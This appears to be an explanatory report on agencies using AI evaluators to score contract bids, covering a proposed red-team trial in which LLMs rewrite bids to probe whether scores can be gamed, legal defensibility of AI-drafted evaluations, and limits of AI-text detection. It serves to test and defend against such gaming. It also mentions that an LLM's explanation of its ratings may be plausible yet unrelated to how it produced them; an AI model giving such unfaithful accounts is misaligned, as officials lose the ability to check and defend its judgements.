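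The human score also seems worth protecting for its own sake. Baumann and colleagues compared real conference reviews written by people with those a detection tool had labelled as AI-generated, using 8,015 papers that had both. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the human scores favoured the accepted one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI scores. The comparison is reasonably fair because the committee could see both kinds of review, though the committee may have discounted reviews that sounded like a chatbot.

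An independent check requires people to read bids, and agencies bought the software mainly to save that time. An agency with 500 bids could compromise by having people read every bid near the cut-off and a random tenth of the rest, without seeing the software's scores. This would show the agency whether the software was rejecting many bids that its readers would have kept.

### Trying to game the tool before using it

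Baumann and colleagues want conferences to attack an AI reviewer deliberately before they rely on it, and their own experiment is a good template. An agency could adapt it to bids:

1. Take 120 bids from finished competitions, with the firms' permission, and keep them on a secure system.
2. Give several LLMs the solicitation and have them rewrite each bid. One version may change only wording and order. Another may do what a careless firm might do, such as deleting caveats and adding promises.
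3. Score every version with each AI evaluator under consideration, and score the originals twice to see how much scores vary without any edits.
4. Have experienced officials score the versions without knowing which are rewrites. Nobody should read two versions of the same bid.
5. Compare the changes in AI and human scores, and count how often a weak bid overtakes a strong one.

| AI score after a rewrite | Blind human score | Likely explanation |
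|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises about as much | The bid became clearer |
| Rises | Stays the same or falls | Bidders can game the tool |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | This kind of rewrite doesn't pay |
| Stays the same | Rises | The tool misses clarity that people value |

Most of the work is human reading. Suppose a rewrite raises AI scores by 0.45 points and leaves human scores unchanged, and individual scores are as noisy as in the example above. With 60 bids and one reader for each version, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. With 120 bids and three readers for each version, it would do so only about once in a hundred trials. The larger test takes 720 readings for each kind of rewrite. At an hour per reading, that is 18 weeks of one person's time, which is a lot for one agency but very little for a government that plans to use the tool everywhere.

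Human scores are an imperfect benchmark, since polish can sway hurried readers too. The trial should therefore include some edits whose correct effect on the score is known. For example, replacing "eleven people on the day shift" with "a highly experienced team", with no other change, should lower the score, and removing an honest warning about a risk should not raise it.

The agency has to test the exact model and instructions it will use because, as Baumann and colleagues note, routine configuration choices can create or hide apparent effects. It should also repeat the test after each update. If the tool flags errors in bids, the agency should decide beforehand how many false alarms it will tolerate. Baumann and colleagues cite rates as high as 35% for tools that look for errors in papers. Bidders could still game a tool that passes, because they will have years and a strong financial motive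 to find tricks the testers didn't think of.

### A decision that the agency can explain

Even with better scores, officials need to be able to explain the award. Tillipman argues in *Abdicated Judgment* that some uses of AI evaluators would put US agencies at serious risk of losing in court. When a losing bidder sues in the Court of Federal Claims, the judges apply the standard of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies' decisions generally. Under *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision, the agency has to show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) also requires the award to reflect the official's independent judgement.

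Tillipman imagines an understaffed official whose AI tool rates the bids, drafts the evaluation and recommends a winner. The official reads the tool's fifty-page report, finds no apparent errors and adopts it. If a losing bidder sues, the official can repeat the ratings but can't explain how the tool reached them, and the vendor's licence may prevent the agency from finding out. The file is longer than a hurried human team would have produced, but no one at the agency can defend the judgements in it.

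Officials have always adopted the work of evaluation teams without retracing all of it, and courts allow this. Tillipman acknowledges this objection but replies that an official can question human evaluators, ask them to clarify a finding and send them back to reconsider. An LLM will also answer questions about its ratings, but its explanation may be plausible and still have little to do with how it produced them. People also invent reasons afterwards, so the difference is probably one of degree. The difference matters more when a vendor controls the records that might show how the LLM produced its ratings.

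Tillipman doesn't want courts to ban these tools, but sets four conditions for their output. It should include reasons in a form people can read. Those reasons should follow the solicitation's criteria. Each conclusion should cite the supporting content in the bid. Evaluators should be able to question, revise, add to or reject the output in a way that reflects real judgement rather than "cosmetic editing".

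The third condition should help most against gaming, because an official who follows the link can see whether a "strength" is based on a staffing plan or just an adjective. But a tool could meet all four conditions and still be easy to game. For example, it might credit a firm for promising weekly quality reviews that the firm has no intention of holding, explain why the promise meets the criterion and cite page 12. The conditions would make an award easier to defend in court, but officials would still have to judge whether the promise is credible.

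### What to tell bidders

Bidders are entitled to know the criteria, and losing bidders need reasons they can challenge. Baumann and colleagues go further and ask conference organisers to publish the instructions, model versions and other details of any AI tool, so that outsiders can check for biases. In a contract competition, the same details would let every firm test and revise its bid on a copy of the evaluator until the bid's score stopped rising.

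A reasonable compromise is to disclose the use of AI but withhold some of the settings. Before bids are due, the agency would say which tasks the software performs, what it can't decide and when a person reads the bid. The Special Operations Command notice that Burr & Forman quote already describes the tasks. The agency would withhold the exact instructions, the model version and the size of the gap that triggers a second look. It would also save everything, so that an independent auditor could inspect the system at any time and a court could do so after a protest.

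An agency's instructions to its evaluation software must not contain criteria that the solicitation lacks. If the agency tells the software to reward experience with a particular database, it has to tell bidders too, because that changes what counts as a good bid. It can reasonably withhold details such as how the software splits up a document or how many times it scores each section.

Keeping the model secret probably helps less than agencies might hope. There are only a few leading models, so a firm can test its bid on all of them, and insiders would probably learn the settings anyway. Selecting questions at random may be more useful. An agency could publish thirty scenario questions and, after the deadline, draw three for firms to answer live. Every bidder would know the rules, and preparing for all thirty questions would be more like learning the job than tuning an essay.

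### Why detecting AI text doesn't solve the problem

If an agency could identify every AI-written bid and throw it out, good writing would again take effort and regain some of its value as a signal. NIH has taken a step in this direction by refusing to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original ideas and using detection software to find them. If it detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct inquiry or end the grant.

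A detector would have to be extremely accurate to work for contract bids. Suppose that 80 of 100 firms draft with an LLM, about the share of proposal teams in Loopio's survey that used generative AI. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The agency throws out 73 bids, including one written by a person. Of the 27 that remain, 8 are AI-written, and they come from the firms that were best at hiding it. The agency has lost most of its competition and still can't be sure that a person wrote any given bid.

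Some conferences have moved away from bans. FAccT, which covers the fairness and accountability of computer systems, prohibited AI-generated text in papers for 2026. For 2027 it will allow such text if authors disclose it and take full responsibility (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026). STOC has a similar rule. A disclosure rule gives honest authors no reason to hide their methods, though it doesn't make their papers better.

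Detecting AI-written text also doesn't show whether a bid is informative. A small firm that gives an LLM its real staffing plan may send a more informative bid than it could have written alone, but a detector would flag it. The detector would miss a bid writer who types "proven, robust and fully compliant" by hand because the evaluation software is thought to score those words highly.
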